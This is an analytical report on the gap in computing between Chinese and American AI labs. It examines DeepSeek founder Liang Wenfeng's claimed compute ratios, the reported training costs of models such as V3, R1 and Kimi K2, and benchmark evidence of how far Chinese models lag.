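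The meeting almost certainly took place. *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么* (李 and 温, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in DeepSeek confirmed both the meeting and the content, and that DeepSeek did not reply. Fortune (2026) carried a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek had suspended a second funding round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the online reports of the comments, though Bloomberg had not verified the transcript. The transcript is therefore credible as a record of what Liang argued, but the investor probably did not check every number in three hours of talk.

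The transcript is inconsistent about how far behind DeepSeek is. In the edited version in 华尔街见闻's *4小时、118个回答，梁文锋内部交流回应一切*, Liang first puts the lag at 12 months, then at 12 to 18, then at 6 to 12. Liang's summary, in Wu's translation, is "two years behind, and we did it with a twentieth of America's compute", but the next remark puts the lag at one to two years. Zhang's English news report, *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, gives only the estimate of 12 to 18 months, which makes the claim look more precise than it was.

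### A twentieth of what

"America's compute" could mean the chips a leading American lab owns or the operations in one of its training runs. Liang did not specify.

According to the transcript, DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, 85 times as many. If OpenAI's fleet grew at a steady rate from 103,000 in 2023, it had about 420,000 in 2024, or 21 times DeepSeek's number. So if Liang meant chips, the claim would compare DeepSeek's fleet in 2026 with an American lab's fleet about two years earlier.

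A weakness of this reading is that DeepSeek released V4 in April. Chips that arrived in April or May cannot have trained it, so the fleet that did must have been smaller.

The figure of 20,000 is also hard to reconcile with an older estimate. ChinaTalk's introduction to the 2024 interview cites a guess by Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had access to more than 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips through its parent company's clusters. Those could equal 20,000 H100s if about 35,000 of them were the much slower H20s, but then DeepSeek would have had this capacity long before the spring of 2026.

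Liang may instead have meant training runs. In the transcript, Liang estimates that the largest models in the world have about 800 billion active parameters. Training a model of that size on the 33 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro would take 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 16 times as much as V4-Pro's pre-training. That is also close to 20 times. However, American labs do not publish their models' sizes, so the 800 billion figure is a guess, and a lab with more chips would probably use more text.

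### How much comes from waiting

If Liang meant operations, the claim is that DeepSeek can match an American model's results one or two years later with a twentieth of the operations. For a follower to achieve that saving just by waiting, training recipes would have to become 4.5 times as efficient each year if the lag were two years, 7.4 times if it were 18 months, or 20 times if it were one year.

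The table shows what share of the original operations a follower with an average recipe would need at several published rates of progress.

| Yearly improvement in recipes | After 12 months | After 18 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57-fold (Patel and Han's small experiments) | 1/1.6 | 1/2 | 1/2.5 |
| 3-fold (close to several common estimates) | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| 4-fold (Amodei's guess) | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 |
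| 10-fold (best guess in Epoch AI's essay) | 1/10 | 1/32 | 1/100 |

If the computing needed to match a given model falls threefold each year, a lab that trains its model two years later needs a ninth as much. DeepSeek would then have had to cut its computing only by a further factor of 2.2 to use a twentieth. With a lag of 18 months, that further factor rises to almost four. Distillation could account for much of it, and DeepSeek's engineering for the rest.

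At Amodei's rate of fourfold a year, a two-year lag explains nearly all of DeepSeek's claimed twentyfold saving. At tenfold a year, an average follower would need only a hundredth of the original operations after two years, so DeepSeek would be using five times as many as average. DeepSeek's achievement is remarkable only at the slowest rate, where it would be using an eighth of the operations an average follower would need after two years.

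Much of the claimed twentyfold saving, perhaps most of it, probably comes from training later, when any competent lab could get the same result with less computing. Export controls do not produce this saving, but they may contribute to the delay if a lab has to wait until the result needs little enough computing for the chips it has.

Liang's two ratios are also hard to reconcile. Both can hold, as they did for Alder and Birch, if recipes improve 80-fold over a two-year lag, but that is almost ninefold a year. More likely, DeepSeek's handicap had shrunk since 2024, given how few operations per token V3 needed.

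Liang told the investors that DeepSeek wanted to cut the lag to six or even three months while still using a fraction of America's compute. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, an average follower needs 58% of the operations used to train the original model after six months, and 76% after three. To match the model with a fifth of the operations, DeepSeek would need a training recipe about three to four times as efficient as the leaders'.

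### Four Huawei cards for one Nvidia card

Wu points out that the "four to one" remark doesn't specify the chips or the task. The chips are fairly clear from the context in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). Liang had just said that systems built from Huawei's Ascend 950 could fully replace Nvidia's GB200 and GB300, at a somewhat higher price. The only drawbacks, Liang said, were that it took four Huawei cards to do the work of one Nvidia card and that the Huawei cards came two years later.

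The ratio depends on which two chips are compared and on the number format. Each ratio in the table is Nvidia's figure divided by Huawei's, with the 950's speed in 16-bit arithmetic assumed to be half its 8-bit speed.

| Nvidia chip against Huawei chip | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 against Ascend 950DT | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| B300 against Ascend 910C | 3.3 | 6.6 | 2.5 |
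| H200 against Ascend 950DT | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| H200 against Ascend 910C | 1.3 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Four to one slightly understates Nvidia's advantage for the chips Liang seems to have meant. The GB300 uses B300 chips, so its advantage in peak speed is five to one. The GB200 trained V3 about 15% more slowly than the GB300 in Nvidia's tests. If the 950 reached the same utilization as the GB300, it would take 4.2 of them to match one GB200 chip, so four is a fair round number for that comparison.

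The ratio does not apply to the choice Chinese labs actually have, because the fastest Nvidia chip that the United States licenses for China is the H200. Two 950s match an H200 in arithmetic, and a single 950DT comes close to one in generating text.

Using four Huawei 950DTs in place of one B300 doubles the cost of the cards rather than quadrupling it, because Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs half as much as a B300. Liang also says in the transcript that he would write off an Nvidia card over five years but a Huawei card over three at most, because after that it would use too much electricity to be worth running. An hour on four Huawei cards would then cost $3.04, or 3.3 times the 91 cents for a B300. But the four Huawei cards would be cheaper than a B300 at the prices sellers in China were asking in November.

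### The bill for a frontier run

Liang also told the investors that training a model as large as the world's biggest would take 50,000 GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s. These numbers repeat the four-to-one ratio, so they are not independent evidence for it.

The statement doesn't say how long the run lasts, and without that the number of chips means little. At the speed the GB300 reached in Nvidia's tests with V3, 50,000 of them would train a model with 800 billion active parameters on 33 trillion tokens in 30 days. In 90 days they could process 100 trillion tokens. At the same utilization, 200,000 of Huawei's chips would take 37 days to train the model on 33 trillion tokens. Liang's numbers therefore fit either a short run on as much text as V4-Pro was trained on or a longer run on much more.

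DeepSeek's 20,000 H-equivalents could do the shorter run in about nine months at the speed its H800s reached when training V3. "Can't train it" therefore means that DeepSeek can't train it in a reasonable time while also doing research and serving users. 李 and 温 also quote Liang as saying that the figure covers only training, not research. By Denain and Wu's estimates of the final run's share of total computing, the research would need three to nine times as much computing as the training run.

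Liang said that DeepSeek couldn't afford such a run even if it spent all 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) from the funding round. This looks wrong for the hardware at American prices, since 50,000 B300s at $40,000 each cost $2 billion, or about $4 billion with servers and networks. But some sellers in China were asking $3.4 million for a server in November. At that price, the same number of chips would cost about $21 billion if each server holds eight. Liang's claim may well be right for a Chinese buyer, and here the export controls clearly raise the cost.

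Supply is an even tighter limit. The 200,000 Huawei cards would be nearly a fifth of the Ascend 950s that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Huawei had allotted DeepSeek 16,000 cards, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, or 8% of what the run would take. Liang told investors that so few chips were available at a reasonable price that DeepSeek's buyers would have done extremely well if they managed to spend 20 billion yuan in 2026.

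### Lin's one to two orders of magnitude

Lin Junyang spoke in January 2026 at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and the AI company Zhipu, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Particle.news' *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking U.S* summarizes him as saying that American computing resources were one to two orders of magnitude (10 to 100 times) larger. That range is wide enough to include many different comparisons.

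- **Whole countries.** Chinese companies may have a little over three million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including rented chips. Nvidia's output in 2026 alone is more than seven times that. Some of it goes elsewhere, but American companies also have chips from earlier years and from other makers, so a national gap of around tenfold is plausible.
- **Research spending.** OpenAI spent about 23 times as much on R&D compute in 2024 as Z.ai did in a partly later period, and 35 times as much as MiniMax.
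- **Single labs.** OpenAI's fleet in 2025 was 85 times the size that Liang gave for DeepSeek's in May 2026.

Lin also complained about how labs use their chips. 3DTested quotes Lin as saying that OpenAI devotes a massive amount of computing to next-generation research, while Chinese labs are "stretched thin" because serving customers takes most of their computing. This makes the gap in computing for research larger than the gap in chips. If an American company with ten times the chips spends half its capacity on research and a Chinese one spends a fifth, the American company has 25 times as much computing for research.

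None of this changes how many operations it takes to train a model, except gradually, because labs that run fewer experiments have fewer chances to improve their training recipes. Lin's ratio doesn't measure that effect.

Business Today (2026) presented the remarks as an explanation of how export controls give America its edge. But the roughly tenfold gap in total capacity reflects both the controls and the shortage of capital that Liang also mentioned to investors. Without the controls, MiniMax would still have far less money for computing than OpenAI.

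### What the speakers stood to gain

In 2024 Liang said that DeepSeek had no plans to raise money. But it was competing for researchers, and the chance to close a gap with better ideas made its work attractive to them. He ended his answer about the factor of four by saying that DeepSeek was trying to close these gaps.

In May 2026 Liang was asking investors for 50 billion yuan. The one-twentieth claim helped because it presented DeepSeek as both exceptionally efficient and short of computing, which money can buy. Liang told the investors that all the visible differences between Chinese and American AI, even in talent, could be attributed to computing. But in the questions afterwards, as translated by The Low Down, Liang said that the American lead in high-quality training data came mainly from an earlier start, and that more money or chips would not speed up DeepSeek's work on it. That fits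 the 2024 interview, in which data accounted for half of the problem.

Liang also had reasons to praise Huawei. A state investment fund took part in the round, and ChinaTalk reports that investors asked more questions about training on domestic chips than about any other subject. Liang said DeepSeek bought Huawei chips mainly to support the Chinese hardware ecosystem.

Remarks that worked against Liang's pitch deserve more trust than the ratios. A fundraiser gains nothing by saying that the company will struggle to spend the money, and it doesn't help Huawei to say that its cards are worth running for three years at most. According to ChinaTalk, Liang also said that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If the transcript is right, DeepSeek has a reason to understate how many chips it has, which would make the claim that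 it uses a twentieth of the computing look more impressive than it is.

Lin's motives are harder to guess. Lin leads research at a company that uses most of its chips for customers, and so has an obvious interest in saying research gets too few. Setting low expectations is also safe, and Lin put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. The timing may also have mattered, because Washington was about to publish its new licensing policy for the H200 and Beijing had to decide how many of the chips to let in.

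Other companies can use the same figures to support opposing positions. Nvidia wants to sell chips in China, so it benefits if people take the one-twentieth figure as evidence that Chinese labs keep up despite a ban, which then only costs American companies sales. Huawei benefits when buyers compare whole systems, because a system with enough chips can hide the four-to-one gap between individual chips. American labs that favour the controls, such as Anthropic, can cite the two-year lag in Liang's sentence as the result they hoped for and the gap in total capacity as its cause.

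## Claims of very cheap training runs

DeepSeek's reputation for cheap training rests mainly on one figure, the $5.576 million it reported for training V3 in December 2024. In *DeepSeek v3*, the software developer Simon Willison concluded that it was now possible to train a frontier-class model for less than $6 million. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, investors sold technology shares, and Nvidia's fell by about 17%. The figure also matters for export controls, because a chip shortage seems to pose little threat to a lab that can train a leading model so cheaply.

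### V3's $5.576 million

The sum is the number of chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per hour. The table combines the costs in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* with the later breakdown for R1 in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which assumes the same rent. R1-Zero is an experimental model that DeepSeek trained while developing R1.

| Work | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 | Part of which figure |
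|---|---|---|---|
| V3, pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 | V3's $5.576 million |
| V3, extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 | V3's $5.576 million |
| V3, post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 | V3's $5.576 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 | R1's $294,000 |
| Creating R1's training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 | R1's $294,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 | R1's $294,000 |
| Earlier research and experiments | unknown | unknown | neither |

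DeepSeek's reported pre-training hours are physically plausible. For a run of 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, they imply a utilization of about 35% of the H800's 16-bit peak. Even at the chip's 8-bit peak with no idle time, the run would have needed 460,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported almost six times that.

The same calculation in Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives a utilization of 23%, because it uses an 8-bit peak of 1.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Epoch AI found no evidence that DeepSeek had understated its costs, and was instead puzzled that the run had been so expensive.

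Other estimates of the chip-hours are similar. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general formulas to predict about 2.5 million. Nvidia's test of the same model on H100s, at 368 trillion FLOP/s per chip, also implies about 2.5 million. Nvidia's test is the stronger evidence because it measured the speed.

Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders can't verify how many tokens of text DeepSeek trained it on, as Amodei points out. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text in the reported hours, utilization would have been 69%, nearly twice what Nvidia reached with the same model. To hide a run that large, DeepSeek would have had to understate both the text and the hours.

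The $2 hourly rent is less certain than the number of GPU-hours. *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so it probably didn't pay rent for this run. V3's training would have cost $4.2–8.4 million at the $1.50–3.00 per hour that Denain and Wu assumed, and $14.7 million at the $5.28 that Yan and colleagues used for an H800. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the cloud company RunPod charged $2.49–2.69 per hour for an H100 in April 2026. At that price, the training would have cost about $7 million.

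Research affects the total cost more than the rental price does. DeepSeek explicitly excluded earlier research and test runs on designs, algorithms and data from its reported cost. If final runs took up the same 10–23% of its research computing as at the labs that Denain and Wu studied, DeepSeek spent $24–56 million on computing for V3, not counting salaries. V3 also learned some of its reasoning from a model in the R1 series. The 5,000 GPU hours reported for V3's post-training can't include the training of that model if it took roughly as many hours as R1-Zero's.

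As a figure for one final run, $5.6 million is low but not extraordinary. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and would cost $62 million at the same rental price. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss 120B took 2.1 million H100-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), or $4.2 million at $2 an hour. An American lab's final run can therefore cost as little as V3's, although the comparison doesn't show which lab trains more efficiently, because gpt-oss 120B came out later and has only about 5 billion active parameters.

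### R1's $294,000

DeepSeek didn't disclose the cost of training R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The reported cost of $294,000 covers 147,000 chip-hours, nearly all of them on a cluster of 512 H800s. DeepSeek used the cluster for 198 hours to train R1-Zero and for about 80 hours to train R1.

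R1 started from V3's base model, which had already taken 2.78 million chip-hours to train. Including those hours raises the cost of R1 to about $5.9 million. DeepSeek also tested its methods on a 30-billion-parameter model using older A100 chips, but its table doesn't include those tests.

Before the disclosure, Epoch AI had guessed that the additional training cost about $1 million. It assumed that the model generated 65,536 answers in each training step, a figure taken from DeepSeek's earlier work. In a related experiment with a 32-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek used only 512. If R1-Zero also used 512 and Epoch AI's other assumptions are correct, its training took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is just over 1% of what the chips could have performed in the reported time. Such low utilization is plausible for reinforcement learning, so it does not suggest that DeepSeek left out chip-hours.

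Patel and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek kept secret how much computing R1's training took because the figure would reveal how many chips the company had. The later disclosure doesn't support this, since R1 needed only a quarter as many chips as V3 and less than two weeks of training.

The new $294,000 figure covers only the last stages of training, but some news reports compared it with the cost of entire models. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech’s massive AI spending* compared it with Amodei's forecast that building a new model could one day cost $100 billion, but that forecast was about future models much larger than R1.

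### Kimi, MiniMax and V4

The $4.6 million figure for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking has much weaker support. It comes from an unnamed source quoted by CNBC, as Willison noted. Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, said on Reddit in November 2025 that it was "not an official number" (Lv, 2025, *Moonshot AI’s CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*). He added that the cost was hard to quantify because much of it went to research and experiments.

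The figure is close to what it would have cost to pre-train K2, the underlying model. K2 has 32 billion active parameters, and Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, according to iTiger's *Yang Zhilin Responds*. That takes 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 2.4 million H800 chip-hours at V3's speed, which would cost $4.8 million at $2 an hour. If the source meant pre-training, the figure leaves out the reasoning training that turned K2 into K2 Thinking. An article published by the United Nations University nevertheless took the figure as a sign that the "compute moat" protecting rich labs was disappearing.

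MiniMax reported a cost of $0.53 million for its reasoning model M1. *Buy versus Build an LLM* lists this as the cost of three weeks of reinforcement learning on 512 H800s. Before that stage, MiniMax had trained an existing model, with 46 billion active parameters, on another 7.5 trillion tokens. This took about 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $3.4 million at V3's training speed and $2 per GPU-hour. The earlier stage therefore probably cost about six times as much as the reinforcement learning, and neither figure includes the original model's pre-training.

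The estimate of about $16 million for V4-Pro covers only pre-training. V4's post-training relied heavily on distillation from DeepSeek's own models, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage, Deepseek ships a good enough model for almost nothing*. A complete estimate would include the cost of training those models.

### DeepSeek's spending on hardware

Critics of the $5.6 million figure often cite Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who estimated DeepSeek's total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at $944 million. Deccan Herald's *How much did it cost to train DeepSeek* reported the server estimate as $1.3 billion.

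The estimate assumes that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including around 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. It comes from SemiAnalysis's own model of the chip market, not from DeepSeek's accounts. DeepSeek shared the chips with its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, which also used them for trading. Amodei valued the 50,000 chips at about $1 billion, but he took their number from SemiAnalysis, so his figure does not independently confirm the estimate. Liang's later figure of about 20,000 H-series equivalents suggests that the estimate may be far too high for DeepSeek alone.

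Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure for V3, because the $1.6 billion is the price of the whole fleet and V3 used about 4% of the chips for 57 days. Servers and operation would come to about $51,000 per chip, or $1.45 an hour over four years of constant use. At that rate, V3's 2.788 million chip-hours would cost about $4 million.

A lab that can't rent chips has to buy a cluster before it can train anything. SemiAnalysis puts the average cost of servers at $32,000 per chip, so the 2,048 chips used for V3 would cost about $66 million. For such a lab, $66 million is a better measure of the barrier than $5.6 million. Export controls can also prevent it from buying the cluster at all.

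### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

In a January 2025 essay, Amodei argued that V3's low cost was roughly to be expected. Anthropic had spent "a few $10M's" training Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, while DeepSeek trained V3 in November and December 2024. If costs fall fourfold a year, a comparable model should have been three to four times cheaper by then. Amodei also judged V3 to be worse than the leading American models, by a margin equivalent to about a twofold difference in cost, so a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much and still be on the trend.

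The argument depends on what Sonnet cost and on an allowance for V3's lower quality. If Sonnet cost $30 million, V3 was about five times cheaper, a smaller drop than Amodei's trend predicts. If Sonnet cost $50 million, V3 was nine times cheaper, slightly more than the trend predicts. Without the quality allowance, V3 would be ahead of the trend in both cases. The allowance is Amodei's judgement, based partly on Anthropic's internal tests, while DeepSeek reported that V3 performed comparably to Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

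Amodei also had a stake in the conclusion. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and the same essay calls for stronger export controls, which would be harder to defend if a Chinese lab had made advanced chips unnecessary. Outsiders can't check what Sonnet cost, but Epoch AI reached a similar view of V3. It noted that Meta's Llama 3 70B had taken about twice as much computing as V3 and performed much worse, and attributed the difference to better algorithms. It estimated that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American labs in efficiency.

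Amodei wrote that DeepSeek did not have far fewer resources than American companies, and that the controls were not the main reason for its innovations. This claim also helped his case for the controls, because opponents argued that they had backfired by forcing Chinese labs to innovate.

Epoch AI estimates that training the reasoning model R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, including its base model, and that OpenAI's o1 took 4 × 10²⁵. It calls the o1 figure speculative because it assumes that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and used little computing for post-training. If training recipes improve threefold a year, the seven months between GPT-4o and V3 account for about a factor of two of the tenfold gap. The remaining factor of five could reflect better engineering at DeepSeek or errors in the estimates. If each estimate is off by a factor of three, the true gap could be from about twofold to almost fiftyfold.

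Prices are an even worse guide to training costs. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, 27 times DeepSeek's price for R1. Epoch AI attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin.

### How to check a claim about training costs

- **Scope:** Does the figure cover one stage of training, the whole final run or the research as well? Including research can raise the total four- to tenfold.
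- **Chip price:** Which chip and hourly price does the figure assume? Chip-hours are comparable only between similar chips. At the speed GB300s reached with V3, pre-training V4-Pro would take 2.2 million chip-hours, fewer than V3 took on H800s, although the run is three times as large.
- **Base model:** Did the lab start from an existing model? A newcomer would have to train one too, unless it could use an open model.
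- **Borrowed outputs:** Did another model write or grade the training data? The cost of training that model may be missing from the figure, even if it belongs to the same lab.
- **Date:** How much older is the model used for comparison? A later model should be cheaper anyway, because training recipes keep improving.

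## What the record of models shows about the effect of the controls

Any estimate of the export controls' effect has to start from the models Chinese labs have trained. Ideally, it would compare these with the models the same labs would have trained if the United States had never restricted chips, but nobody can observe those.

On a plot of capability against training compute, models released at about the same time form a rising line, because using more compute with the same training method usually produces a better model. If the controls raised the compute needed to reach a given capability, Chinese models should fall below the line formed by American models released at about the same time, and the gap should have widened as the rules tightened. If the controls only limited how much compute Chinese labs used, their models should lie on the American line, but at lower compute and with lower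 scores.

Such a chart shows only the number of operations, so it would not reflect slow chips or high hardware prices, even if they doubled what a lab had to pay.

### Capability against training compute

Epoch AI has estimated both quantities for many models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks into one score, scaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. The table lists some well-known models up to the end of 2025.

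| Release | Model | Country | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | United States | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 125.8 |
| June 2024 | Qwen2-72B | China | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 125.3 |
| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | United States | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 127.8 |
| July 2024 | Mistral Large 2 | France | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 128.3 |
| September 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B | China | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | 129.3 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
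| February 2025 | Grok 3 | United States | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | United States | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 141.6 |
| July 2025 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking | China | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 145.3 |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | United States | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 139.6 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | United States | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | China | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 145.1 |

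The Chinese models reached their scores with fewer training operations than the American models of the same date whose training compute is known.

The closest match is between Alibaba's Qwen3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, open models that were released less than two weeks apart in the summer of 2025 and trained with almost the same amount of computing. Qwen3 scored 5.6 points higher. A line through the scores of OpenAI's two models from that August, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-5, rises by about 9 points for every tenfold increase in computing. On that line, a model would need 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match Qwen3's score, four times what Alibaba used.

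The true advantage could be much smaller, since the error ranges of the two scores overlap slightly. OpenAI's model also has only about 5 billion active parameters, against 22 billion for Qwen3. It therefore takes less computing to run, but is probably less capable than a model with more active parameters trained with the same amount of compute.

A fourfold advantage for a Chinese lab is the reverse of Liang's 2024 estimate. Both could be right, because Liang was comparing Chinese labs with the best foreign training methods, which American labs may not use for the models they give away.

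Other pairs fit the same pattern but are harder to interpret. xAI's Grok 3 took almost 90 times as much computing to train as R1 and scored slightly lower, but Epoch AI thinks it was inefficient for its size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took eight times as much as R1 and scored 2.3 points higher, compared with the gain of about 8 points expected from the OpenAI line.

The comparison probably overstates the Chinese models' advantage in computing efficiency. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for most of the best American models, including small ones such as OpenAI's o4-mini, which scored 144.9 in April 2025, three months before Qwen3. If o4-mini took as little computing as Qwen3, the Chinese advantage disappears. Distillation also leaves some computing out of the comparison, because a student model's total does not include the operations used to train its teacher.

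Still, there is no sign in the record that the controls pushed Chinese models below the line relating OpenAI models' scores to their training compute. Between R1 in January 2025 and Kimi K2 Thinking in November, the best Chinese scores rose by almost 6 points at nearly the same training compute. On the OpenAI line, a gain of that size corresponds to a fourfold increase in training operations.

### Training compute over time

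The compute used to train the leading Chinese models grew quickly at first and then stayed about the same. DeepSeek's 67-billion-parameter model of November 2023 was trained with 8 × 10²³ FLOP, a twenty-sixth of what GPT-4 used. Ten months later, Qwen2.5-72B used a fifth as much as Llama 3.1 405B. Most of the leading Chinese models of the following year used between 3 and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max was an exception at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, though that estimate is speculative, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro reached about 10²⁵ in April 2026.

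How far Qwen3-Max trails American models in training compute depends on which one it is compared with. By speculative estimates, GPT-5 took about four times as much computing to train as Qwen3-Max, and xAI's Grok 4 took 33 times as much. Epoch AI concluded in April 2026 that the gap in training compute between Chinese and American models had grown, though not dramatically.

A fixed supply of chips would explain why labs' training runs stayed the same size for a year, but it can't have been the only reason. At the speed of DeepSeek's H800s and $2 per GPU-hour, training Qwen3 would have cost about $8 million, and Alibaba could have afforded a much larger run. It may have preferred to use its chips for experiments and customers, or wanted a model that was cheap to run.

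### How far behind the models are

Several groups, including Epoch AI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), have measured the lag in months. CAISI's measurement is in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026), and Clark (2026) reports AISI's results in *Import AI 465*. Nathan Lambert gave a less formal judgement in the newsletter Interconnects.

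| Period | Source | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best open and closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| April 2026 | CAISI | V4-Pro and American models in five fields | about 8 months |
| First half of 2026 | Clark, citing AISI | V4-Pro and GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity tasks | 4 to 7 months |
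| July 2026 | Interconnects | Overall impression after Kimi K3 | 3 to 5 months |

CAISI uses a method from school testing that gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ)). It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On the resulting scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. V4-Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving.

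CAISI found V4-Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek reported that it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were two months older. The two evaluations differ because they used different tests. V4-Pro came within 3 percentage points of GPT-5.5 in three mathematics competitions, but it was 33 to 39 points behind on a set of hacking challenges, a private test of abstract reasoning and a private test in which models translate programs into other languages.

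CAISI is not neutral, because it is part of the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. But it chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, while DeepSeek could choose which results to publish. Private tests are also harder to prepare for. Leech suggests in *The best Chinese LLMs offer* that Chinese models may cope less well with unfamiliar tasks, and mentions that the Yi model from the Chinese company 01.AI scored a quarter lower on a set of mathematics problems when researchers replaced them with new ones. If such drops are common, public benchmarks understate how far Chinese models lag and overstate how much capability Chinese labs get from each computing operation.

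If V4-Pro matches GPT-5, it did so eight months later with about a seventh of the training operations. Training methods that become three times as efficient each year would account for a factor of two. The remaining factor of about three could come from better engineering, distillation and errors in the estimates. The figure for GPT-5's training compute is a guess, and the figure for V4-Pro covers only pre-training.

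Measuring the lag in months can also be misleading, because when the leaders improve faster, a lab can stay the same number of months behind while the difference in capability grows. Epoch AI estimates that open models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, lag by four months, or 8 ECI points. It compares this difference to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI about eight months. Epoch AI's earlier estimate was three months and 7 points.

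### Kimi K3 and the newest estimates

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 convinced many observers that Chinese models had nearly caught up with American ones. K3 beat the best American models of the time, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in a test of website design and similar coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Moonshot published results for 35 benchmarks. K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

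The government evaluation *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly worse at hacking than the newest American models. The blogger Zvi notes in *On Kimi K3* that a preliminary, unofficial estimate of K3's ECI score is exactly on the trend of earlier Chinese models, so by that measure K3 is a normal step forward for Chinese AI.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and 10–15% over the preceding year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, gave around 3% in October. A percentage gap shrinks automatically as more models approach full marks, as they have in the mathematics competitions that CAISI used.

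These figures also predate the American releases of November. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the ECI. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier, so the American record rose by 20 points in that year. The usual pace since the first reasoning models had been 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. No Chinese model has an equally recent published score.

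### What a tenfold gap is worth in months

The ECI scores allow a rough estimate of how much a shortage of computing should set a lab back. Meta's Llama 3.1 models share a training recipe and a release date but differ in size. Meta trained the smallest with 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the largest with 3.8 × 10²⁵. They scored 115.2 and 127.8, a gain of about 8 points for each tenfold increase in training compute. The same calculation for OpenAI's pair of models gives about 9 points. If the leading labs improve by 14 points a year, a lab with the same recipe and a tenth of the training compute should trail them by seven or eight months.

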